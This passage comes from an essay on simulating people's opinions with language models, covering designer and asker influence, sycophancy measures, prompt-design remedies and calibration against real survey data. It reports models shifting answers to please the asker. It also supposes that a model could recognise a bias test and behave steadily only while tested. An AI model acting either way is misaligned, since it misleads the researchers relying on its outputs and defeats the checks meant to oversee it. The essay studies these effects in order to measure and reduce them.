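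Merging the lists would help, but the designer would still have to decide what "fully informed" includes. A month of work in a barn with group pens might teach the farmer more than all eight readings, and a prompt can't supply that experience. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later wiki entry by Yudkowsky and other editors, describes people who know everything the AI knows and can consider all the arguments. Under that ideal, the designer wouldn't have to choose a list, but a prompt has to omit almost everything.

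The designer also has to choose the order of the readings, which could change the result. Support might be 50% when the charity's four readings come last and 38% when they come first. The designer then has to decide when reflection stops. If the model reconsiders its answer in five rounds, support might run 50%, 58%, 62%, 55%, 47%. The charity could stop after the third round, when the farmer seems to have made up his mind, and report 62%, while the association could continue to the fifth and report 47%.

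Finally, the designer has to decide what counts as the same person. A man who comes to believe that a sow's suffering matters as much as his own might sell the herd, and it is unclear whether his opinion would then be a hog farmer's. To keep him recognizable, the designer might remind the model in each round where he started. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), simulated Korean citizens debated policy for three rounds. About half of those played by the main model, GPT-6-sol, changed sides, but far fewer did when the prompt restated each one's starting position in a single line. The reminder also greatly reduced switching in the other five models.

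A commenter on Trott's post collected earlier objections of this kind, including Richard Ngo's point that there is no canonical way to scale up a human. Someone has to decide which changes make the farmer wiser and which turn him into a different person.

### The laundering argument

Revel and Pénigaud mention a proposal to simulate citizens' assemblies and use their conclusions to align powerful AI with human values. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, are wary of giving such outputs binding force. The farmer shows why a simulated verdict might not deserve it:

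1. A simulated reflective verdict has authority only if it tracks what the person would conclude.
2. The simulated verdict varies with choices of the designer that the person's own reflection would not follow.
3. No observed reflective verdict exists to correct the simulated one.
4. So the verdict's authority may be borrowed for the designer's view.

The conclusion is only that this *may* happen. The charity could be right about crates and about what the farmer would think. But readers of the published verdict can't tell whether it came from the farmer or from the reading list, and the charity may not be able to either.

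Rivelli (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with the broader argument that an AI's output alone can't justify a claim about what ought to be done, and that people have to supply the values and take responsibility for them. The laundering argument is less strict about simulation, since under it a verdict that really tracked the farmer's reflection would carry weight.

### Could a fair procedure be enough?

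Some verdicts have authority because of how people reached them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) argues that this is true of deliberative polling, which James Fishkin developed. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced materials, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree about the issue can still agree that this is a legitimate way to change someone's mind. If the farmer's readings were balanced in the same way, perhaps the simulated verdict could have authority without matching what a real farmer would conclude.

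But the legitimacy that Hewitt and colleagues describe depends on real participants. They say the process respects autonomy because people change their minds by recognizing reasons they endorse. When a model writes that the farmer found the veterinarian's report convincing, no real farmer has recognized or endorsed that reason.

Their experiment also shows that similar changes of opinion can come about in different ways. They had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with chatbots, or travel as a control, and compared the changes with those in four earlier deliberative polls. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction after a policy conversation as after deliberation, with no such association in the control group. But deliberation had brought opinions closer together, reducing the standard deviation by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, while after the chatbot conversations it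 was 0.10 to 0.11 higher. Hewitt and colleagues warn that matching results would not prove that the underlying process was the same.

A fair procedure can still limit the designer's influence. If the charity and the association agreed on the readings, their order and a stopping rule before seeing any output, neither could steer the result. This would be fair to both of them, but the farmer would have had no part in it, and the result would not be his opinion.

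### Real reflection also depends on its path

The farmer's own thinking would depend on what he read first and whom he talked to. The comment under Trott's post includes an objection to Yudkowsky, from a reader named Marcello, that someone's mood on hearing an argument could influence which arguments they came to trust. If real reflection works like that, a simulation that gives different verdicts for different reading lists may be accurate.

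In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had 173 people choose between pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a small win and one with a low chance of a large win, and also name a price for each gamble. Of these people, 127 put a higher price on the riskier gamble every time they had chosen the safer one. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, so the method of asking helps determine the answer. If choosing and pricing can bring out opposite preferences within an hour, a month of reflection may not lead to a single verdict.

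This objection weakens the charge that variation proves a simulation wrong, but it also makes "what the farmer would conclude" ambiguous. Let $V(r)$ be the chance that he would support the ban after following path $r$, meaning a particular set of readings, order and length of reflection. Any single figure for his reflective support is then a weighted average

$$\sum_r w(r)\,V(r),$$

where the weights $w(r)$ say how much each path counts. A perfect simulation would get every $V(r)$ right, but someone would still have to choose the weights, and nothing about the farmer settles all of them.

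If real farmers would end up between 25% and 40% depending on the path their reflection took, every weighting of those paths would give a figure in that range. The simulated verdicts ran from 15% to 70%, and the part of that spread outside the farmers' range is leakage. The 15 points within it reflect the path dependence of human reflection, but an honest designer can still move the result by up to that much by choosing among defensible paths.

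In the studies that compare the two, simulated people often react to information very differently from real ones. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered voters. It gave language models 13 traits of each voter, including party, age and income, along with the same balanced policy briefings. On five questions about the opposing party, scored from 0 to 10, real participants became 0.21 points less hostile. Simulated participants became 0.50 points more hostile with GPT-5.1. They became 1.04 to 1.42 points less hostile with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and barely changed with DeepSeek V3.

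Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefings with articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess. With GPT-5.1 and Gemini, hostility fell by 0.75 points, more than three times the fall among people who went through the whole event. An article about chess gives a Republican no reason to think better of Democrats, so some of the apparent response to evidence must come from something else in the prompt. The comparison with real participants is limited because they also had moderated discussions and sessions with experts, while the models only read.

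Jang and colleagues found that simulated people respond to another cue that would hardly affect a real person's reflection. They gave simulated participants an argument against their current position and varied only its supposed source. When the prompt presented the argument as something they had said themselves, 81% to 93% changed sides, depending on the model. Far fewer did so when it came from another participant. A real farmer would remember that he had never made the argument. A designer who writes the reading list as the farmer's own notes, perhaps only to make it easier to read, could therefore change the simulated farmer's verdict even though the facts stay the same.

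### What deliberation by real people can check

Deliberative polls come closest to showing what people think after reflection. In 2017, South Korea held one on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated participants from real survey records, using each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, and ran the process with six models.

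| | Before information | After information | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel, share for resuming | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Simulated panels, lowest to highest | 29% to 89% | 34% to 63% | 31% to 49% |

Reading summaries of both sides' arguments lowered support for resuming construction in five of the six models, by as much as 28 points, while real support rose by about 2. After the simulated debates, a majority in every model favored stopping construction. All six models could output the real panel's recommendation to resume, but the simulated answers didn't reflect it, and giving the plant a fictional name made little difference.

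These simulations were less detailed than the real event, which included expert presentations and a three-day session. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Better descriptions and longer reasoning might narrow the gap. But if models can't yet reproduce how a few days of study changed the views of a well-documented group, there is little reason to trust their predictions of how years of thought would change one farmer's views.

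When simulated participants converge on a view, a leaning they share through the model can explain it at least as well as reflection does. In Jang and colleagues' debates on other policy questions, groups of six participants simulated by GPT-6-sol tended to end up in much the same place whether all had started on one side, all on the other, or half on each. But participants who never saw one another's contributions ended up in nearly the same place too, usually on the side that the model's personas had favored in the survey. On five of seven questions, the real population's opinion lay outside the range of endpoints, though that opinion was measured in ordinary surveys and might also have moved after deliberation.

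The closest check on the simulated farmer would be to give both reading lists to real hog farmers. Suppose their support is 40% after the charity's list and 25% after the association's. The real gap is then 15 points and the simulated gap is 55, so the leakage is 40 points. This check would show whether the simulation exaggerates the effect of the readings, but it would measure opinion after an afternoon rather than a month. The same shortage of answers makes it hard to check programs that predict what an unconscious patient would choose.

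The designer could also show the verdict to the farmer himself. This works best when the verdict is at what Yudkowsky calls a short distance from the farmer's present views, so that the farmer should readily agree. At longer distances, his reaction proves less. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the extrapolated outcome and approve or reject it, but worries that this would give the past a veto over the future. Americans of 1800 would have found much of the year 2000 horrifying, including changes that most people now consider progress. Likewise, the farmer might reject a verdict that he would accept after reflection, and the further a verdict is from his present views, the harder it is to check.

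### Is there a shared verdict to find?

Claims about reflection often go beyond one person. Instead of its Iowa farmer's view, the charity could publish a claim about what *any* farmer would conclude with enough information, which would imply that farmers who disagree haven't thought enough. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption behind such claims, that societies share a deep common goal beneath their disagreements. In their view, people disagree about fundamental values and still live together because norms, courts and legislatures settle their conflicts.

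Leibo and colleagues also deny that there is one correct way of reasoning that everyone accepts. An outsider who can't assess an argument can see only that some audience accepts it, not whether it is a real insight or a clever rationalization. Someone reading a simulated farmer's reflections has a similar problem, because the simulation can produce fluent reasons for either verdict.

Their criticism of Yudkowsky seems a little too strong. They read his proposal as implying that all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding or too little thought, but he tells the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree and to leave options open where they diverge. He also lets a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. His proposal is only useful if extrapolated wishes agree enough, though, and nobody has shown that they do. Revel and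 Pénigaud make the related argument that a public's collective will does not exist independently of the procedure that measures it. They would use AI tools they call AI Reflectors to help real people reflect, and use the results to guide further discussion.

*Position* (2026) calls Yudkowsky's proposal "volitional all the way down" because its standard of correctness is always what people would want. Under that standard, an AI that concluded that idealized people approve of kindly deception would deceive. The paper instead proposes holding AI to constraints such as accuracy, honesty and competence, some of which people can check today. For example, an auditor could check whether the charity's account of the bar-biting study is accurate without knowing what the farmer would conclude. But all eight readings could be accurate and still leave the two lists 55 points apart, so accuracy doesn't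 determine which of them the farmer should read.

### Disagreement as a reason to abstain

Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should not guess when spread and muddle are high can be adapted to simulated people. The designer runs the simulation many times, making different defensible choices about the readings, their order, the stopping point and the description of the person. If nearly every run gives the same answer, the designer reports it. Otherwise the designer reports the range of answers and says there is no verdict.

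The designer would abstain on crates because support ranged from 15% to 70% across paths. If the question were whether farms should treat injured sows promptly, and support stayed between 92% and 97% on every path, the designer would accept the answer.

Like a specification curve, this test covers only the choices the designer thought to vary. The Korean debates would have passed when their starting positions were varied, because they kept ending in the same place, and DeepSeek V3 would often pass because it hardly reacted to the briefings. Two control readings would catch some of these cases. Articles about chess shouldn't change the farmer's answer, and an offer of full public funding for new barns should affect it if cost was a main objection. If the chess articles change a simulated farmer's answer and the funding offer doesn't, he isn't responding to the content of what he reads.

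Abstaining leaves the law on crates as it is in the meantime, which suits the association better than the charity. Yudkowsky suggested that a warning should need less agreement than a push toward something specific, though by the end of the same essay he no longer thought that such a rule clearly belonged in the AI's starting design. By that rule, a simulation in which the farmer often comes to regret his position could be a reason to talk to some farmers, even if it is too unstable to count as a verdict. Jang and colleagues see a similar use for simulated debates, as a source of arguments for people to examine. The charity could give real farmers the readings that moved the simulated farmer most, along with the association's best replies. It could also campaign for the ban in its own name.

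## Which tests and prompt designs reduce the asker's influence?

An asker can detect much of their own influence on a simulation by changing one thing in the prompt and running it again. These tests cost little and need no human respondents, but they only measure the influence. To remove it, the asker needs a different prompt, for example one that hides the asker from the model or sets the facts about the simulated person before the interview starts.

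### Tests that need no human data

One test is to reverse the question. Half of the simulated residents say whether the council should close Main Street to cars on weekends, and the other half say whether it should keep the street open. If 60% say yes to closing it and 55% say yes to keeping it open, the total is 115%, so at least 15 points come from a habit of saying yes. Real people have this habit too, though perhaps not as strongly. The two versions must be exact opposites, because a loose reversal can change the subject, as it did in the experiment by Chapala and colleagues.

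*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same idea to the asker's opinion. For each topic, a user stated one position and, in a separate conversation, its opposite. The paper counts a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with both positions more than 60% of the time, and as opinionated if its agreement rates for the two differed by more than 40 percentage points. Opinionated topics also matter to pollsters, because a model that agrees 90% of the time that remote work is better, and 30% of the time that office work is better, has a leaning of its own that its simulated employees may share.

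Shuffling the answer options and paraphrasing the question show how much a result depends on a particular order or wording. The asker can then report the average result across all versions and how much the results varied.

It also helps to run an unchanged prompt twice, because some simulated people change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. Designers often try to make simulated people more varied by raising the temperature, adding backstories or telling the model to avoid stereotypes. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), these remedies work partly by making each person answer more randomly. With one model, Qwen, simulated people were only 33% to 59% as consistent between two sittings as real people, so a simulated panel showed about twice as much change of opinion as a real one. An asker measuring how many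 simulated people switch sides after a prompt change should subtract the number who switch when the prompt stays the same.

### The asker-swap test, with numbers

Suppose a researcher runs the asker-swap test on the simulated nurse, with the question about assisted dying. Support is 52% with a neutral asker, 64% with one in favor and 41% with one opposed. The spread is

$$G = 64 - 41 = 23 \text{ points}.$$

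If real women of her description would shift by 5 points between the same two askers, leakage is $23 - 5 = 18$ points. Someone without human data knows only the 23-point shift, which is still a useful upper limit on leakage unless real people move *away* from the asker's view.

With 1,000 simulated answers to each version, chance makes the spread uncertain by about 4 points either way. The choice of sentence for each asker could easily matter more, so whoever runs the test should phrase each sentence several ways and leave out arguments. A stated opinion and a personal profile also need separate tests. When Fu and colleagues gave models both, the combined shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts, so a test that changes both at once can't show how much each contributes.

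Two variations help find the cause of the spread. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes both for factual questions. The first attributes the same statement to someone other than the user. If the nurse's answer shifts just as far when the opinion belongs to a newspaper columnist, the model is reacting to the opinion's presence in the prompt, and the asker's approval matters little. The second changes who will see the answer. If her answer shifts less when the asker won't see it, the model was probably trying to please the asker.

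### A bias that every version shares

All of these tests compare versions of a prompt, so they miss any error that the versions have in common. Suppose only 35% of real women like the nurse support assisted dying when the asker is neutral. The simulated 52% is then 17 points too high. If the other two figures are also 17 points too high, the error cancels when the asker subtracts one from the other:

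$$(S_1 + b) - (S_2 + b) = S_1 - S_2.$$

Reversed wording, shuffled options and paraphrases have the same gap. A simulation could pass all four tests perfectly with $b = 17$.

A shared bias can come from the model itself or from the description, since every version contains the same facts about the nurse. Switching to another company's model may not remove the bias, because Aldahoul and colleagues found that assistant training moved several models in the same political direction. The dual-stance test can show that a model has a leaning, but not whether the nurse would share it.

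### Telling the model to ignore the asker

The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to be influenced. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested this with a measure close to the asker-swap test. They added a nudge to each question, such as "I think maybe it's A" or its opposite, with three levels of certainty. Their score is the logarithm, to base 10, of how often the model gives an answer when nudged toward it divided by how often it gives that answer when nudged away. In the example of the nurse, it would be

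$$\log_{10}\frac{0.64}{0.41} \approx 0.19.$$

Across 500 posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. A score of 0.52 means the model gave the suggested answer about 3.3 times as often. Nudges phrased as commands had the strongest and most consistent effect, which is a concern for simulations because their prompts are mostly commands.

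However, the logarithm can exaggerate shifts. Under the paper's method, the highest score, 5.97, means that the model gave the answer about 93% of the time with one nudge and never with the other. That is a huge shift, but it isn't 11 times as large as a shift that scores 0.52, and a few such cases can dominate an average. A difference in percentage points is easier to interpret and can be compared directly with a human shift.

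Instructing the models not to be sycophantic reduced the effect in some and increased it in others, and it helped least where the user sounded most certain. Bhalla and Gligorić then gave the models ten worked examples of a five-step exercise. The model identifies what the user is suggesting, considers how it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, reasons from general knowledge, decides what it would say without the user's assumption, and only then answers. This brought the score close to zero in most models. Llama 4 Scout fell from 0.97 to 0.07 at medium certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to resist nudges, overcorrected and reached −0.37 at high certainty.

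The models in that experiment answered as themselves. For a simulated nurse, the third step could replace her view of assisted dying with the model's own, because that step relies on general knowledge. A designer would have to rewrite the steps so that the model predicts what she would say to an asker with the opposite view. Even then, the target should be the 5-point shift of real women in the example rather than no shift.

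Hiding which side the asker is on may be simpler. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared how strongly two models supported a position when the user called it "my" opinion or "their" opinion, using 60 disputes over matters such as dirty dishes and inheritance. To reduce the user's influence, they let each model consult a copy of itself that couldn't see which side the user was on. Both models mostly accepted the copy's answer.

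A designer can get much the same result by removing details about the asker from the prompt, except those that real respondents would also see, and starting a new session with no memory of earlier ones. If the real questionnaire names a right-to-die charity as its sponsor, the simulated one should too, but neither should mention what the charity hopes the study will find.

### Protecting the facts about a simulated person

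Interviews need another kind of protection, because the interviewer writes new text at every turn. *PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated patient for training and testing mental health interviewers. In one example, the patient's record describes about five months of low mood and about six months of reduced social contact, but the interviewer asks what has changed "during these six months of low mood". A simulated patient who goes along with the question accepts the interviewer's mistake as part of their symptom history, and may repeat it for the rest of the conversation.

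PsyInterviewee keeps what is true of the patient separate from how the patient behaves:

1. The record of clinical facts is read-only. It distinguishes what is true, what is false and what the profile leaves unspecified. Nothing in the conversation can change it, including the patient's own earlier answers.
2. At each turn, the system compares the question with the record. If the interviewer refers to medication and the record doesn't mention any, the patient can neither confirm nor deny taking it.
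3. A separate state tracks how open and how defensive the patient is. The interviewer can change this state, which controls how much the patient reveals and how long the answers are.
4. A checker compares the drafted answer with the record. An unsupported clinical claim can send the draft back for another attempt, though the checker lets trivial inaccuracies through.

The state changes gradually. Openness $o$ starts at 0.35 and moves a fifth of the way toward a target at each turn in which the interviewer's manner gives the patient something to react to:

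$$o_t = 0.8\,o_{t-1} + 0.2\,o_t^*, \qquad o_t^* = 0.35 + 0.32\,e_t - 0.45\,p_t + 0.25\,\rho_t.$$

Here $e_t$ is the interviewer's empathy, $p_t$ is pressure, and $\rho_t$ is a bonus for respecting the boundaries of a patient who has become defensive. The system keeps the target between 0.05 and 0.85. Defensiveness has a similar formula. If the interviewer applies full pressure with no empathy, openness falls from 0.35 to 0.29 in one turn and defensiveness rises from 0.20 to about 0.32. The interviewer can therefore make the patient less open but can't give the patient a new illness.

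Zhang and colleagues compared PsyInterviewee with four other simulated patients on 30 profiles. They adapted 24 of these from synthetic Chinese psychiatric dialogues and wrote the other six. Each patient gave 25 answers to an automated interviewer that had no access to the profile. Two language models scored the interviews from 1 to 5.

| | PsyInterviewee (Qwen as judge) | Best other system (Qwen as judge) | PsyInterviewee (DeepSeek as judge) | Best other system (DeepSeek as judge) |
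|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical claims match the record | 3.68 | 2.69 | 2.31 | 1.37 |
| No unsupported precision | 4.23 | 4.39 | 4.01 | 3.84 |
| No contradictions over time | 4.53 | 4.97 | 4.60 | 5.00 |
| Overall | 3.96 | 3.47 | 3.11 | 2.50 |

Nearly all of PsyInterviewee's advantage comes from the first row, which counts for 60% of the overall score. It was no better than the other systems at avoiding contradictions. DeepSeek gave one of those systems, PSYCHE, a perfect 5.00 for consistency but the lowest possible score, 1.00, for matching the record. PSYCHE's patients made things up and then stuck to them, which a researcher who checks only for consistency would miss.

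Removing the protected record lowered the score for clinical claims from 3.57 to 1.55, which is good evidence that the record makes these claims more accurate. But DeepSeek's average of 2.31 implies that false claims were still common even with the record, because the scoring rules give an interview 3.2 for clinical claims if it has one consequential error and 1.2 if it has two.

PsyInterviewee also had the highest overall score for adapting to the interviewer's manner (4.08 against 3.73 with Qwen, and 3.98 against 3.58 with DeepSeek). However, two of the four measures behind that score only count characters, for example to check whether answers get shorter under pressure. PsyInterviewee did not come first on the other two alone.

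The two judges read the same interviews but differed by more than a point on whether PsyInterviewee's claims matched the record. The Qwen model that judged the interviews had also played both the patient and the interviewer, and no clinician checked either judge. Most importantly for the asker's influence, Zhang and colleagues did not plant false assumptions in the interviewer's questions for the main comparison. The comparison therefore shows that the record reduces invention in ordinary interviews, but not how well it works when the interviewer pushes for a particular answer.

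### Do opinions work like clinical facts?

A patient's record can list most of the symptoms an interviewer will ask about, but a survey respondent's record usually lacks the opinion the asker wants, which is why the asker needs a simulation. If the nurse's record doesn't mention assisted dying, PsyInterviewee's rule would stop her from giving a definite answer about it, and the same would be true of most questions a pollster might ask her.

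One option is to report how many simulated people have a record that settles the question. That would be honest, but few clients would pay for a poll in which 90% of respondents have no recorded view.

Another option is to settle the simulated person's opinion before the interview starts. The designer asks the question once with a neutral prompt, writes the answer into her record and then keeps it fixed, like a clinical fact. In the asker-swap example, support would be 52% with all three askers, and the leakage would be −5 points instead of 18. But if real support is 35%, the record would contain a wrong guess that looks stable in every later test.

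The record could instead contain general predispositions rather than opinions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* gives each simulated person three predispositions, drawn from a fixed distribution, and then sharpens the answers to make the person consistent. Because the predispositions affect every question, an asker can't easily use them to influence just one. The method also corrects the results with real survey totals, including breakdowns by party, so it still depends on human data.

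The remaining option is to get the opinion from the real person. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), every model failed to simulate participants' initial opinions. For some models, the simulated changes of opinion were statistically indistinguishable from the real ones, but only when the models received people's actual starting positions. This suggests that a protected record could be useful for studying how someone reacts to an argument, if the record starts with a view the person really expressed.

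### Descriptions and questions the asker didn't shape

The asker can also influence a simulation before it starts, through the description of each simulated person. In *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes each person's life story without seeing the study, and a check rejects any story that repeats the wording of the survey's answer options. In the Main Street example, this would make it much harder to include a nurse who "strongly supports" safer streets. The researcher still has some influence, because the system takes the list of traits to vary, such as age or experience with AI, from the study plan.

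Hazra and colleagues use simulated people to find faults in a questionnaire, and don't treat their answers as data. The system looks for questions that simulated people interpret in different ways. For a survey on women's access to digital finance in Ethiopia, it flagged questions about using a husband's phone because they made no sense for women who were widowed or had never married. On another survey, it found 49 serious errors that a language model missed when reviewing the questionnaire without a simulation, while that model found 11 that the system missed. Four of the paper's authors rated how serious the errors were, so the comparison may favor their own system. A bad suggestion from the system does less harm than a wrong percentage in a published poll, because the researcher can more easily ignore it.

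Revel and Pénigaud go further and start from what real people write in their own words. In their AI Reflectors, each participant first answers an open-ended question privately, and a language model prompts them to reflect by offering facts, arguments and other people's experiences. Then a model summarizes all the answers, including where people agree, where they can't be reconciled, and what reasons they give. Participants have no answer options, so the order and labels of options can't affect them. They can also reject the framing of the question, for example by writing that the real problem with Main Street is the lack of buses.

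Revel and Pénigaud compare ways of measuring public opinion in a table that lists the framing as "heavy" in ordinary polls and "none" in AI Reflectors. The second label is too generous, because someone still chooses the topic and the opening question, and the model chooses which counterarguments each person sees. Revel and Pénigaud also worry that the model could steer people during the first step or that its political leanings could affect the summary. They describe a design and a research agenda, so there are no results yet on how large these effects are.

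They also suggest testing the summary by writing a set of statements with a known imbalance and checking whether the model exaggerates the majority. An asker-swap test would fit well here too. The same 200 statements about Main Street could go to the model twice, once with the council named as the client and once with the shopkeepers' association, and the two summaries should be the same.

### Two checks on simulated groups

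In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two checks to run before paying for a large human survey. They tested the checks on nine models that played men, women or an average person and rated, on a six-point scale, how harmful various claims could be to particular groups.

The first check is logical consistency. If simulated men rate a claim 2 and simulated women rate it 4, the average person can't rate it 5. In a weak version of the test, the average has to lie between the two groups on most claims. The strong version requires one mixture of men and women to explain the average on every claim within a topic:

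$$\mu_{\text{average}} = q\,\mu_{\text{men}} + (1-q)\,\mu_{\text{women}}, \quad \text{with the same } q \text{ throughout.}$$

If one claim implies that the population is half men and another implies 90% men, the answers can't describe the same population. Of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, only 12 passed the weak test when it required 80% of claims to comply, and 19 passed the strong test.

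This check is hard for an asker to manipulate, because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of the right answer. But it can't detect a bias shared by all three ratings, since adding a point to each leaves the average person's between the other two. Noise may also explain some of the failures. On abortion, Llama 3's simulated men and women differed by an average of only 0.13 points, so a little noise could push the average person's rating outside that range.

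The second check tests whether simulated groups agree and differ where the people using the results expect them to. Simulated men and women should agree that a circle is round but differ on claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. GPT-4 and Mistral showed no gap between men and women on the obvious claims, but no significant gap on abortion either. Each of the other models showed a gap on the obvious claims, failed on abortion, or did both.

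An expectation that two groups will differ doesn't specify by how much. On abortion, Llama 3 met the expectation with a gap of 0.13 points, while Mistral's larger gap of 0.53 failed because it varied too much to be statistically significant. Neumann and colleagues also surveyed a small sample of people, and their figures imply a human gap of about 1.8 points. Both models' gaps were much smaller than that, and Llama 3's was further off than Mistral's.

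The larger problem is that the expectations may be the asker's own. Suppose the consulting firm expects parents to support closing Main Street more than other residents do. It tries ten models, rejects the seven that show no such gap, and reports that parents are especially supportive. The check has then built the firm's opinion into the result under the appearance of quality control. Neumann and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing topics where earlier research had established how men and women differ, though they relied on their own expertise to set the expectations.

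The check would be safer if the asker wrote down the expectations before seeing any output, gave a published source for each one, and left out the question under study. Obvious facts such as the circle are the safest choice, because nobody has an interest in the answer. Where human data exist, even a small survey is better than an expectation.

### Let opponents write the prompt

People who dislike a prompt's result are the most likely to notice that the prompt is slanted. Psychologists who disagree sometimes design an experiment together, which is called adversarial collaboration. This also suits simulations well because running a second prompt takes almost no extra work.

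In the Main Street example, the council's firm and a group of shopkeepers who oppose the closure could each write a prompt for the same residents, using the same survey records. Suppose the firm's prompt gives 61% support and the shopkeepers' gives 43%. Each side can then edit the other's prompt, cutting any line that doesn't come from the records and adding any recorded fact that was left out. The firm's prompt can no longer include the nurse's invented worry about traffic injuries, and the shopkeepers' prompt has to mention that she walks to church. If the revised prompts give 54% and 48%, the published result should be a range of 48% to 54%, along with the original figures.

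The difference between the first two prompts shows how much freedom the designers had, and the difference between the revised prompts shows how much of it remained despite the records. Having one side write the prompt and the other review it takes less work, but reviewers can easily overlook missing facts.

Adversarial writing has its own weaknesses. Each side has a reason to start from an extreme position, so every line needs a source. People without an organized group, such as bus passengers, may have nobody to write for them. Both prompts go to the same model, so any leaning in the model that neither side notices will affect them equally, and they can agree on a figure such as 51% that is wrong.

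### What each remedy blocks

No remedy covers all four routes by which the asker's wording can reach the answer: prediction, format, training and recognition.

| Remedy | Prediction | Format | Training | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the options | No | Yes | No | No |
| Averaging over paraphrases | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Hiding the asker's views and hopes | Partly | No | Mostly | Partly |
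| Five-step reasoning about the opposite view | No | No | Yes for assistants, untested for personas | No |
| Protected record and checker | For recorded facts | No | For recorded facts | No |
| Life stories written without seeing the study | Partly | No | No | No |
| Opponents write or review the prompt | Partly | No | No | No |

Neutral rewording and telling the model what the researcher randomized would also go under prediction in the table, though telling it this makes recognition easier. The asker-swap test and the consistency checks are not in the table because they detect problems but don't prevent them.

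One study can shuffle the options, hide the asker and have an opponent review the prompt for very little money. Together these steps would block the first three routes reasonably well, apart from any leaning built into the model. Recognition is harder to block, because a model can often infer a study's purpose from the question alone.

The tests can also fail because the model recognizes them, a problem Højmark and colleagues ran into. As asker-swap tests become common, descriptions of them will appear in training data, and a model that recognizes one might keep its answers steady for the test but still change them to suit a real client. Askers can make recognition less likely by running each version in a separate session, using their own wording instead of a published template, and placing the line about the asker where it would appear in an ordinary prompt.

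## What can answers from real people verify?

The tests described so far compare versions of a prompt, so they miss any error that every version shares. Finding such errors requires answers from real people, and Hullman and colleagues describe two ways to use them. In validate-then-simulate, researchers show that simulated and real answers agree on some questions, then trust the simulation on questions that no real person has answered. In statistical calibration, they ask both the simulation and a small sample of people the question they care about, then use the differences to correct the simulated result. Some designers also let the people being represented judge their own simulations, but this works less well than one might expect.

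### Agreement on one question, trust on the next

Suppose the consulting firm simulates the town's residents and finds 53% support for a bike lane, compared with 52% in last year's real survey. The firm then publishes a simulated figure for closing Main Street without surveying anyone.

This agreement may not carry over to new questions. Hullman and colleagues set two conditions for trusting it, one of which is that the model never trained on the questions. Otherwise, it may be reproducing answers to the bike lane survey from its training data. Developers of the largest commercial models rarely publish that data, so researchers usually can't check this unless the questions concern events after the model was trained. A review of 53 studies that compared models with human subjects found only one that compared a model's predictions about new scenarios with human predictions of the same results.

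Researchers can get around this condition by listing every question they want the simulation to answer and surveying people about a random sample of them. If the firm has 60 street proposals and surveys residents about 15 drawn at random, the model's accuracy on the 15 is a fair estimate of its accuracy on all 60, even if it has memorized a few.

The other condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to what the researchers are comparing. Suppose 40% of drivers and 60% of non-drivers support the closure, and the model predicts 90% of each group correctly. If its errors all follow the stereotype that drivers oppose the closure and non-drivers support it, simulated support is 30% among drivers and 70% among non-drivers. With equal numbers in each group, total support is 50% in both the survey and the simulation, but the simulated gap between the groups is 40 points instead of 20.

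Egami and colleagues, whom Hullman and colleagues cite, showed that labels that were 90% accurate could bias a regression estimate by roughly 30% and produce 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Checking this condition for a new question requires the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

### A correction worked by hand

Statistical calibration accepts that the simulation is wrong and measures by how much. Suppose the firm surveys 400 randomly chosen residents, and 45% support the closure. It also simulates each of those 400 people, and 60% of the simulated versions support it. Finally, it simulates 10,000 other residents, of whom 62% support it. One method, prediction-powered inference, combines the three figures as

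$$\hat\theta = \bar Y - \lambda\,(\bar f_{400} - \bar f_{10{,}000}),$$

where $\bar Y$ is real support among the 400, $\bar f_{400}$ is support among their simulated versions, $\bar f_{10{,}000}$ is support among the other simulated residents, and $\lambda$ sets how much the simulation counts.

With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $45 - (60 - 62) = 47\%$. The simulation overestimated support by 15 points among the people the firm could check, so the firm subtracts 15 points from the simulated 62%.

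That full correction is actually worse than ignoring the simulation if the model predicts individuals poorly. Suppose the correlation between people's real and simulated answers is 0.4. The best value of $\lambda$ is then

$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)\,(1+n/N)} \approx 0.39,$$

where $n$ is 400 and $N$ is 10,000.

| | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| The 400 people alone | 45.0% | ±4.9 points |
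| Full correction ($\lambda = 1$) | 47.0% | ±5.4 points |
| Tuned correction ($\lambda = 0.39$) | 45.8% | ±4.5 points |

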